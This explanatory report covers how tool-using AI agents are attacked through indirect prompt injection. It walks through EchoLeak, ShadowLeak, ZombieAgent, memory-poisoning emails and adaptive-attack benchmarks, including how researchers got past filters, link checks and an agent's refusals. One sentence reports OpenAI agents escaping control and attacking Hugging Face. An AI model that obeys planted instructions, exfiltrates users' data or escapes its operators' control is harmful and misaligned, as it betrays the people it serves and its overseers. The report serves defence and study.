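# How AI agents widen an organisation's attack surface, and how systems, platforms, processes and people defend it

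## What AI agents add to an organisation's attack surface

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading mail, running a command or querying a database. Organisations connect agents to mailboxes, shared files, source code and payment systems so that staff can hand over a whole task, such as finding the contract a customer asked about and replying to her.

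A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. Any new software adds to it, but an agent adds a further risk because the text it reads can change what it does with its access. Before agents, a stranger's email could harm a company by fooling a person or exploiting a bug in the mail program. When an agent reads the mail, a few well-chosen sentences of ordinary English may be enough to cause harm.

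### How an agent works

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of conventional software and an AI model. The model reads text and produces more text. The agent's developer gives the model standing instructions about its job and its limits. The context is everything the model receives at a given step: those instructions, the user's request and the results of the agent's actions so far. Memory is text that the software stores and brings back into the context later, sometimes in a different conversation. Some of the agent's tools only fetch information, such as by searching files, while others change something in the world, such as by sending a message. The tools need credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) to log in to other systems.

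Suppose an employee asks an agent to update a price list. The software assembles the context and passes it to the model, which writes a request to call the file-reading tool. The software runs that tool with the agent's credentials, adds the file's contents to the context and calls the model again. The model writes the new prices and a request to save them, and the software runs the file-writing tool. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

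The model can only write a request to act on the file, and ordinary code decides whether to carry it out. Defenders can put a check there that does not depend on the model's judgement. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must validate before running it.

An agent's weak point is its context, where tool results go into the same text as the developer's instructions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that most agents treat those results as highly trustworthy, although they come from the least trusted source, the outside environment. A conventional program follows a sequence of steps the programmer fixed in advance, but an agent chooses its next step based on its context, so anyone who can add text to the context has some influence over that step.

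### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, so that the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system beyond the ability to send in a CV.

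The title's comparison is with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases, and carelessly built websites used to put whatever a visitor typed in a form directly into an SQL command, so an attacker who typed a fragment of SQL could read or alter the whole database. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database engine can never run the input as a command.

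David C argues that language models offer no such separation between instructions and data. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A developer can label an email as data, but the label is only more tokens. Models tend to follow such labels because of their training, but nothing forces them to. Training models to favour their developers' instructions, marking outside content and scanning for suspicious phrases all make attacks harder, and tests of how often models obey planted instructions give some idea of how much harder. None of these defences guarantees, as a parameterised query does, that data won't be treated as instructions.

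Even a small remaining failure rate matters, because the attacker chooses the wording and can try again. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison criticises products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If a filter stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent twenty differently worded emails would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. David C concludes that some risk will remain whatever product a company buys, and that a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. This is a judgement about current models and may not hold for all future ones, but an organisation deploying an agent now has to plan for the remaining risk.

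Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the attacker directly tricks a model into producing something its vendor forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both as problems that merely embarrass the vendor. With indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and what the attacker gains depends on what the user's agent can access.

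### One assistant, connected step by step

The table shows a hypothetical office assistant that starts as a plain chatbot. Its owner then adds three connections, one at a time, which let it read email from outside, search company files and send mail. For now, we assume that the chat window displays only plain text.

| Stage | Where an outsider's text can enter | What the assistant can reach | Ways out to an outsider |
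|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Only text that the user pastes in | The conversation | None |
| Reads outside email | Any email to the mailbox | The mailbox | None |
| Also searches company files | Email, and files that outsiders wrote | The mailbox and every file the account can open | None |
| Also sends mail | Email, and files that outsiders wrote | The mailbox and every file the account can open | Email to any address |

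A chatbot is hard to attack from outside. Kim and colleagues describe a single path through such a system, from the user's input to the model's output, with the user at both ends. Once an assistant can read email, anybody who knows the address can put text into its context. The harm is still limited, because a planted instruction can distort a summary but the assistant has no way to send what it reads to an outsider. File search puts much more at stake. It also gives outsiders a second, easily overlooked way to get text into the context, because a company's folders hold CVs, invoices and supplier documents that outsiders wrote.

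An assistant that can read an employee's mail, search files and send email can give an attacker a way to steal data. The attacker sends the employee a message with a paragraph telling the assistant to find the latest salary spreadsheet and email its contents to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message, finds the spreadsheet and emails the contents to that address, using only functions its owner set it up to perform.

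A rough count of the routes for stealing data explains the jump at the last stage. A theft needs an entrance, a store of private data and an exit, so the number of complete routes is the number of entrances times the number of stores times the number of exits. This is 1 × 1 × 0 with email reading alone and 2 × 2 × 0 with file search, so both totals are zero. Adding one exit makes it 2 × 2 × 1, or four. An agent with ten internal databases, no outside text and no exit has no complete routes, although it has more connections than the office assistant. The count is crude, since routes differ in difficulty and in what they yield, but it shows why the number of connected tools is a poor guide to danger.

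Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A single mail connection can supply all three, since it lets an agent read the secrets in a mailbox, exposes it to text from strangers and lets it send messages. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

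A chat window can also create an unintended exit for stolen data. If it loads images automatically, a planted instruction can make the model write an image address that contains the stolen text. The user's software then sends that text to the attacker's server when it tries to fetch the image. A link containing the text does the same if the user clicks it. The earlier assumption of plain-text output therefore matters, because automatic image loading gives the assistant an exit even without permission to send email.

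Willison lists fourteen affected products from April 2023 to February 2025, including versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Slack. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all such problems, usually by blocking the route data could take out of the system, which suggests that this is a practical defence. But vendors' fixes have limits, because a customer who connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination without any one supplier seeing it.

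An agent that lacks one side of the trifecta can still be dangerous, because attackers can do more than steal data. An assistant that can read outside mail and send mail, but cannot search files, could still send the finance department a false payment request from the employee's own address. Kim and colleagues also describe attacks in which the planted text contains no instruction, only false data, such as a wrong value for a payment that the agent then processes. Attacks like these need only a way to get text to the agent and a powerful tool that the agent can use.

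### The confused deputy and least privilege

In the salary theft, the file server receives a valid request from an account with permission to open the spreadsheet, so its access controls work as designed and the attacker still gets the file. Security engineers call a program like the assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks it. The problem is much older than language models, and in conventional software a programmer can usually fix it. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. The worst case to plan for is an attacker who can directly use every tool the model can call.

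The standard way to limit the damage from an injection is least privilege, which means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. If the assistant's job is to answer questions about products, it should be able to search only the folder of product sheets. This shrinks the blast radius, meaning everything an attacker can reach once one component is compromised, but it does not make an injection less likely to succeed. Some restrictions achieve little. For example, letting the assistant reply only to the person who wrote in gives no protection when that person is the attacker.

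Least privilege is hard to apply because some tasks need private files, outside mail and the power to reply. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should drop to the privileges of any party whose text it processes. The assistant could search salary files while it worked on the employee's typed request, but would lose that ability as soon as it opened a stranger's email. The rule would stop the theft, but it would also stop the assistant from using a customer's own contract to answer that customer's question, a task the company may have bought it to do. Much of the debate over agent security is about how to restore some of that usefulness without giving the stranger the files.

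### Three kinds of cyber risk

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) separates three problems that are often discussed as one: attackers who use agents, attacks on the agents an organisation deploys, and harm that an organisation's own agents cause without an attacker. This is one independent researcher's classification, but it is useful because each problem needs different controls. Faster patching and sign-in methods that resist phishing help defend against attackers who use agents. A company protects its own agents by keeping a list of them, restricting their access and controlling what connects to them. For harm that agents cause without an attacker, Koch recommends approval steps, testing and the ability to undo an action.

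Attackers' use of agents has advanced quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers a system that its analysts named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, infers which flaw the patch repairs, then writes and runs an attack, with no human involved. Attackers have always been able to study patches, but a person had to do the work. When software does it, an attack can follow soon after a fix is published, so a company that installs updates once a month may be exposed for most of that month.

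It is less clear how often this succeeds. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told reporters that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and at greater scale. Defenders therefore have less time to fix them.

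Agents have also done harm unprompted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

From here on, this report covers attacks on and through an organisation's own agents. This topic overlaps somewhat with others. An attacker can use one agent to attack another, and a limit on what the office assistant may send protects the company whether a stranger misled the assistant or the assistant made a mistake.

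### Four layers of defence

The defences against such attacks fall into four layers. The systems layer is the model, its filters and the surrounding code that controls what the agent may do. For the office assistant, a defence in this layer might be a rule in ordinary code that blocks outgoing mail once a stranger's text has entered the context. The platforms layer consists of the cloud services, marketplaces and connectors that agents run on, including their default settings. If the mail provider's connector requests access to the entire mailbox by default, most customers will probably grant it.

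The processes layer is an organisation's routines for reviewing, approving, monitoring, responding and recovering. These include checking what the assistant can reach before it goes live, reading its logs, and making sure someone can cancel its credentials, even at the weekend. Logs are valuable because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, and David C suggests that failed tool calls can reveal those early attempts. The people layer is the staff who connect agents to accounts, approve their actions and report problems, together with their training. It includes the employee who is asked to approve a message and spends only a couple of seconds deciding.

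Defence in depth means arranging several controls so that one failure does not let the whole attack through. Dehghantanha considers it mandatory for agents, on the ground that no single safeguard is reliable against the worst inputs. Its value depends heavily on whether the controls fail separately. Suppose that each of the four layers fails to stop an attack 20% of the time, and that the failures are independent. The chance that all four fail is

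0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases some shared fault defeats every layer at once, and that in the other 90% the layers fail independently as before. The chance that all four fail becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0016 = 0.1014, or about 10%.

With the shared fault, the combined failure rate is more than sixty times as high as it would be if the layers failed independently. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but any similar choice would show the same pattern. Adding a fifth independent layer with the same 20% failure rate would leave the total at about 10%, while halving the probability of the shared fault would reduce it to about 5%. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the shared fault. If each layer still failed 20% of the time overall, with half of those failures due to the shared fault, each test would give the same result as it would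 for independent layers, but the combined failure rate would still be 10%.

An organisation can easily give an agent and its safeguards the same weakness by accident if it runs them all on one language model. The same model might run the office assistant, screen its incoming mail, summarise its logs and write the short explanation that an employee reads before approving an action. Text that misleads the model in one of these roles may then mislead it in the others. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this in which a misled agent gives its human approver a misleading reason for the action, or spreads the harm over several steps that each look harmless.

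A single failure rate for each layer also hides much variation between types of attack. Chu argues formally that a control which inspects only one kind of material cannot detect an attack carried entirely in another. For example, a filter that reads incoming text cannot detect a tampered software package. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, and real attacks often leave traces in more than one place. It is still a useful warning, because a control that stops 80% of attacks on average may stop none of a particular type, and an attacker can choose that type.

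### What researchers have studied and what they have not

Research on attacks against AI agents is uneven. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed 98 sources up to July 2026 and extracted 284 distinct attacks. More sources covered prompt injection (38) than any other type of attack. The largest group of attacks, with 70 of the 284, worked through the tools that agents use, including those connected by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. Attackers can exploit a tool's written description, for example, because the model reads it when choosing which tool to call. Only four sources dealt with attacks that gradually redirect an agent's goals or plans. These counts reflect what researchers have studied and are weak evidence of how often criminals use each method.

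The imbalance is sharper among defences. Of the 452 safeguards in the same review, 247 try to prevent an attack, 141 try to detect one, and 48 try to contain one, for example through least privilege. Another 14 repair a compromised system, and only two concern recovery after an incident. The two people who classified the safeguards agreed on the type only 69% of the time before reconciling their answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but no plausible reclassification would make the recovery count large. If injection cannot be fully prevented, how to respond after a successful attack deserves far more study.

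Testing is also thin. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairs in which a source proposed a particular safeguard against a particular attack. In 382 of them (57.9%), nobody had tested the safeguard against that attack. Of the 278 tested pairs, 139 showed only limited protection and 32 showed strong protection. Those 32 make up fewer than one in twenty of all the proposed pairs.

Most of the research in Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026 concerns attacks that take effect at once. In a slower attack, an email might lead the office assistant to save a note in its memory that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the assistant might act on the note three weeks later. Neither conversation alone contains the whole attack. Chu sorted the papers into a grid of 28 cells by the part of the system under attack and how long the attack takes. The six cells for the slowest attacks on coordination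 between agents, on the wider ecosystem of tools and packages, and on governance received 6.3% of the entries, compared with about 21% if the entries had been spread evenly. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that unfold across separate sessions.

Part of that gap may come from Chu's method. Chu coded the papers alone, and the search largely left out vendors' advisories, reports by hired attack testers and talks at hacker conferences, where practitioners tend to describe faults in marketplaces and connectors. Kim and colleagues searched more widely, including industry papers and vulnerability records, and their 128 papers contain 51 methods of attack and 60 of defence. Yet they name only one representative work on managing agents' credentials, compared with nine on designs that separate an agent's privileges. The systems layer has a large experimental literature, while much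 of the evidence on platforms, processes and people comes from incidents.

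## How an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works across Microsoft's office software, including Outlook and Teams. To answer an employee's question, it searches the mail, files and chats that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that a stranger could make Copilot leak that material by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. Aim Labs and Microsoft disclosed it on 11 June, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

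Copilot could not send email on its own, so the researchers had to find another way to get the data out. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of how they did it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later matched each step to the control that failed in *EchoLeak*. They worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so their case study helps explain Ravia's account but does not independently confirm it.

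### How the email reached the model

The first control was a classifier meant to detect prompt injections in incoming content and block them before they reached Copilot's model. Aim's email got past it because the instructions seemed addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ordinary business email is full of instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop this email would probably have stopped many harmless ones. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real injections to train a better classifier on.

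The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's context. The search covers the mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, so a stranger's email could end up in the same context as a confidential plan, and nothing at this step kept them apart.

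The attacker still needed Copilot's search to retrieve the email. Such systems commonly convert each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then choose the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on many routine office subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. They did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

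Once the email was in the context, its instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a language model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is a new name for the confused deputy problem.

Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. The attacker prevented this by planting an instruction to the recipient, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to mention the email. If a model selects which sources to cite, an attacker who manipulates the model can also hide the source of the attack.

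### How the data got out

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat window turns into formatted text, links and images. Microsoft's software removed links to outside websites before the employee could see them, but only if they were written in the usual form, with the address directly after the link's text. It missed another Markdown form that puts the address on a separate line. An attacker could therefore show the employee a link that carried the stolen data.

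The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which the browser would load without a click. The software also missed image addresses placed on a separate line.

The last remaining control was the Copilot page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were, so the researchers looked for one that would forward a request to an outside address. A SharePoint feature did this only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams feature required no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the data. The policy did not block the theft because the browser had contacted only a permitted site.

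The classifier, the link filter and the image policy each failed for a different reason, and any one of them would have stopped the image version of the attack if it had held. Aim's researchers could work on one layer at a time and move on once they had beaten it. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would therefore understate their chance of success, because it gives the odds for an attacker who meets each layer only once. Against a patient attacker, several beatable layers increase the effort an attack takes more than they reduce its chance of success.

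### Severity, the fix and known victims

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. According to the rating's components, listed in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the attack works over a network, is not complex, and needs neither an account nor any action by the user. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), states that Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to act, and that nobody had exploited it. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product.

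Customers would have found it hard to check this, because the email resembled ordinary mail and the browser contacted only Microsoft. Ravia also knew of no administrator setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers stayed exposed until Microsoft fixed the flaw about four months after the report, but the fix then reached all of them without any work on their part.

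### What a zero-click attack means for staff

EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning that it worked without the victim clicking, opening or approving anything. The employee only had to use Copilot normally. An earlier version required the employee to click a link, and another required them to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site, so a careful person could have refused. In the final version, the only visible sign might have been a broken image in Copilot's answer.

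Training staff to distrust odd links could therefore have reduced losses from the first version but not from the last. Reddy and Gujral still recommend telling users that outside content can steer an assistant, and labelling answers that draw on such content. The label would be more reliable if ordinary code added it, because that code can record which passages the search retrieved, whatever the model writes. But the browser might fetch the image before the employee had read the label, which would then be too late to stop the theft. The label could still prompt someone to report the answer, which would help the security team investigate.

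### ShadowLeak and the loss of visibility

Unlike EchoLeak, ShadowLeak leaked data without sending it through the user's browser. The security company Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and writing a report, and that users can connect to Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a demonstration in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, for example as white text on a white background. When the user asks for research on the day's mail, the agent reads that email, finds an employee's name and home address in another message, and opens a web address that contains them. The agent's browsing tool runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request does not pass through the user's computer or the company's network.

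This prevents the company's web filters and the monitoring software on its computers from detecting the theft. A policy on loading images would not help, because the agent makes the request itself and the chat window displays nothing. Radware also found no limits on which sites the agent could open that were comparable to the limits on images. A customer's main remaining control was deciding whether to connect the mailbox.

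The researchers needed several attempts to develop the attack. The agent refused a direct request to send personal data, and then refused disguised versions. It sometimes complied when they named the browsing tool and told it to keep retrying. It complied in every repeated test once they also told it to encode the data first, claiming this was for security. The National Cyber Security Centre suggests that failed tool calls can reveal an attack in preparation, but this is less useful here because an attacker can rehearse on their own account. The victim's logs might then show only the successful attempt.

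OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August. In mid-July, before the fix, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly warned that a malicious email could cause a model to leak data. The heise online article *ShadowLeak* points out that he did not mention that the company already had a concrete report of such a flaw.

OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open them only exactly as supplied. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker supplies a set of fixed addresses, each standing for one character, and the agent spells out the stolen data by opening them in order. ChatGPT never alters an address, but the attacker can read the data by seeing which ones it opens. Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, less than two months after the first fix, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. The following September, according to a timeline by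 ThreatCluster (2026), the security company Check Point disclosed another way to take Gmail data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI shut down the internal service that made it possible.

### Whether the weakness persisted in July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) brings together four disclosures about other agents from July 2026. In one, a model obeys text planted by an outsider, as in EchoLeak, while the other three have different causes. This evidence does not fit well with the article's claim that all four stem from a single flaw in what surrounds the model, and that the model itself behaves properly in each case.

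In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack resembling EchoLeak, in which one email tries to plant a false memory in a personal agent, an assistant that keeps notes about its user between conversations. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later acted on it in a new conversation. They trained a model to write the emails by having it practise on a local imitation of such an agent, then sent one email per test case. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6.

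Those results come from background operation, in which the agent checks the inbox on a timer. When the user asked the agent to check the mail, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Background operation made the attack more effective and meant that the user no longer had to ask the assistant a question, the only user action that EchoLeak still required.

A plain request to silently save the memory failed in all 56 cases against both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, as did four variations on it. Both models resisted crude injections but remained vulnerable to carefully optimised ones. Newer models may do better, but testing them only with simple attacks would not show whether they do. Filters also performed poorly. DataSentinel, a program for detecting prompt injections, missed about 92% of the trained model's emails.

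The flaw disclosed in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, was an ordinary software bug. Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could fake a button click to start one of nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) inspected the code and confirmed the flaw. The attacker cannot write the instructions, and needs the victim's browser to have a malicious extension that can run code on Claude's website. By default, the user must still approve the task. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in that mode and 9.6 when users had switched on "Act without asking", which removes the approval step.

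Claude for Chrome is also a confused deputy here, but not because a model mistook data for instructions, and the flaw is present whichever Claude model the user selects. Manifold reported the flaw in May and says one line of code that rejects forged clicks would fix it, but the flaw was still there in mid-July, eight releases later.

In the third disclosure, researchers at the security company Semgrep used ten training examples to corrupt a freely downloadable model so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole. This attack happens before an organisation installs the model and does not involve a planted email.

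The fourth was a study and did not involve an attack. The security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and 931 of them changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, including four that can destroy data. Even a careful check of what an assistant can read and where it can send data may be out of date a few weeks later.

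### Bugs to patch or a property of the design

Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a bug, giving it a catalogue number, a severity rating and a fix. There is a good case for this, because the link filter and the image policy each had a specific flaw, and fixing either one would have stopped the automatic leak. No customer is known to have lost data. Waiting for a model that cannot be misled would have left customers exposed for much longer than four months.

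More flaws of this kind were disclosed after the fix. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records another flaw that could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, from October 2025, which also scored 9.3 and required no action from the user. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June 2026, covers a third, which scored 6.5 and did require user action. Microsoft knew of no exploitation of either later flaw. The advisories describe all three flaws as command injection but do not explain how the later two worked, so it is unclear whether they resembled EchoLeak. The lower score in 2026 may mean that Copilot is becoming harder to attack, but a single score is weak evidence.

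Ravia disagrees, arguing that EchoLeak exploited design flaws common to assistants that retrieve outside text. Aim Labs extends the warning to any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input. Aim had a commercial interest in this broader claim because it offered safeguards against such attacks. But Willison, commenting on Ravia's account, made a similar point, calling EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in how many controls the researchers got past and in not requiring the user to click.

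The dispute is largely about which step of an attack a patch changes. The ShadowLeak fix made it harder for data to leave, which addresses one part of the lethal trifecta. ZombieAgent shows how hard it is to block every exit, even for a company that controls the whole service. Blocking exits also doesn't stop the memory attack, which works without any data leaving. In all of these attacks, the model follows instructions in a stranger's text, and it was still doing so in July 2026, after more than a year of patches. On that step, the evidence favours the view that the weakness is a property of the design.

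Reddy and Gujral propose designing assistants so that they never use mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They argue that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but their table of defences marks a default of using only internal sources as insufficient against zero-click theft. They filled in the table by reasoning, without running experiments, so it doesn't settle whether the rule would work. If software enforced the rule strictly, the email in EchoLeak would never have entered the context alongside internal files. This would make Copilot somewhat less useful, as strict forms of least privilege tend to do. Designs that separate instructions from data try to preserve more of that usefulness.

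The two views also differ on who has to do the work. Only the vendor can repair a faulty link filter. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, contrasts such bugs with the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch changes. The customer can partly control that authority by choosing which mailboxes and files to connect and whether the agent may act without asking.

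## Testing how often models obey planted instructions

An organisation deciding whether to connect a mailbox to an agent needs to know roughly how often the agent's model will obey an instruction planted in an email. AI developers, security firms and universities publish many estimates, which range from below 1% to above 90%, sometimes for the same model, because the tests differ greatly in what they let the attacker do.

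### How an injection test works

A test case usually pairs a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. The testers plant an instruction in something the agent will read during the task, run the agent and check whether it did what the attacker wanted. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the check is usually a program that inspects the agent's tool calls or the state of its environment. Some tests also use a language model to judge outcomes that a program cannot.

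*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Vanderbilt University, combines 40 tasks that a programmer might delegate, such as debugging and deploying software, with 56 attacks. In one case, a script contains a comment with an instruction to upload the user's private SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers. The agent runs inside a sealed-off copy of an operating system, where the testers can record every command. They also ran the tasks without attacks to check that the agent was useful, because an agent that did nothing would never obey an injection.

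The measured attack success rate depends on how runs are checked. Across 19 mostly older models, the average rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when a program did. The language model was told not to count runs in which the agent only noticed or quoted the planted text.

Testers report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ greatly. If an attacker makes 200 attempts on each of ten tasks and succeeds once on each, the rate is 0.5% of attempts but 100% of tasks.

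### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Early benchmarks replayed a fixed list of injections. This made results easy to compare, but developers could train their models to resist those injections, while a real attacker can write new ones. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025.

An adaptive attacker adjusts to the defence by trying several wordings, keeping those that came closest to working, and writing variations on them to try next. A person can do this by hand, or a program can automate it, often using a language model to write the variations.

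In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. For most of these defences, developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

Two of the defences only changed the text given to the model. One marked the trusted parts, and the other repeated the user's request after the outside content. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's goal as a step that company policy required before the agent could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help much against this, because the harmful step appears to be part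 of that request.

Other defences used adversarial training, in which developers train a model to ignore example attacks. Attacks on one such model, Meta SecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% of the time when the attacker adapted. Nasr and colleagues note that training image-recognition models on a fixed set of attacks did not protect them against new ones. Those models gained meaningful protection only when developers generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

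The team also tested four filters that scan text for injections. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attacking program had access to each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often would not have. One successful injection claimed that a new company policy required staff to log calendar changes by deleting a tracking file. It looked like ordinary office text, as did the email that got past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak.

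More than 500 people also took part in an attack contest. Together they broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. The team gave its attackers generous computing resources to find out whether each defence could fail, and did not measure how much a break would cost a criminal.

### What tests found in late 2026

Models have since improved, but adaptive attacks still work. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) started from injections on real websites. The researchers, from the AI company Perplexity and from Purdue and Rutgers universities, collected suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. A panel of three language models found injections in roughly 58,000 of them.

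The researchers ran the adaptive test on seven models, using 1,024 tasks. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task, beginning with the original injection. After each failure, one language model reviewed what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. With rewriting, the attacker succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. The researchers did not run this test on some of the strongest models then available, such as GPT-6 Astra.

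Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much harder to push into actions than into false answers. Attacks meant to change something, such as a file or an account, succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5, compared with 40.57% for attacks meant only to alter the answer. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 28.52% and 81.43%. The more dangerous attacks, those meant to change something, succeeded 59% to 91% of the time against the other five models.

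*FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, covers newer models. It adds attacks modelled on real ones to professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It tested 22 models with k = 5, which usually means five tries per case, and its error margins suggest about 200 trials per model. The lowest attack success rate was 2.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, followed by 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The highest was 91.4%, for xAI's Grok 4.5. Differences between neighbouring models in the ranking mean little, since the margin of error is 3.8 points either way for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Fable 5.2, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

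Models rank differently on another benchmark. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, includes results from Gray Swan, a company that sells attack testing. Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, choosing attacks that had worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%. The 15-attempt figure was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. On PromptArmor's benchmark, two Gemini models did better than any Claude model. The two benchmarks tested different model versions, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither shows that one developer's models are safest in general.

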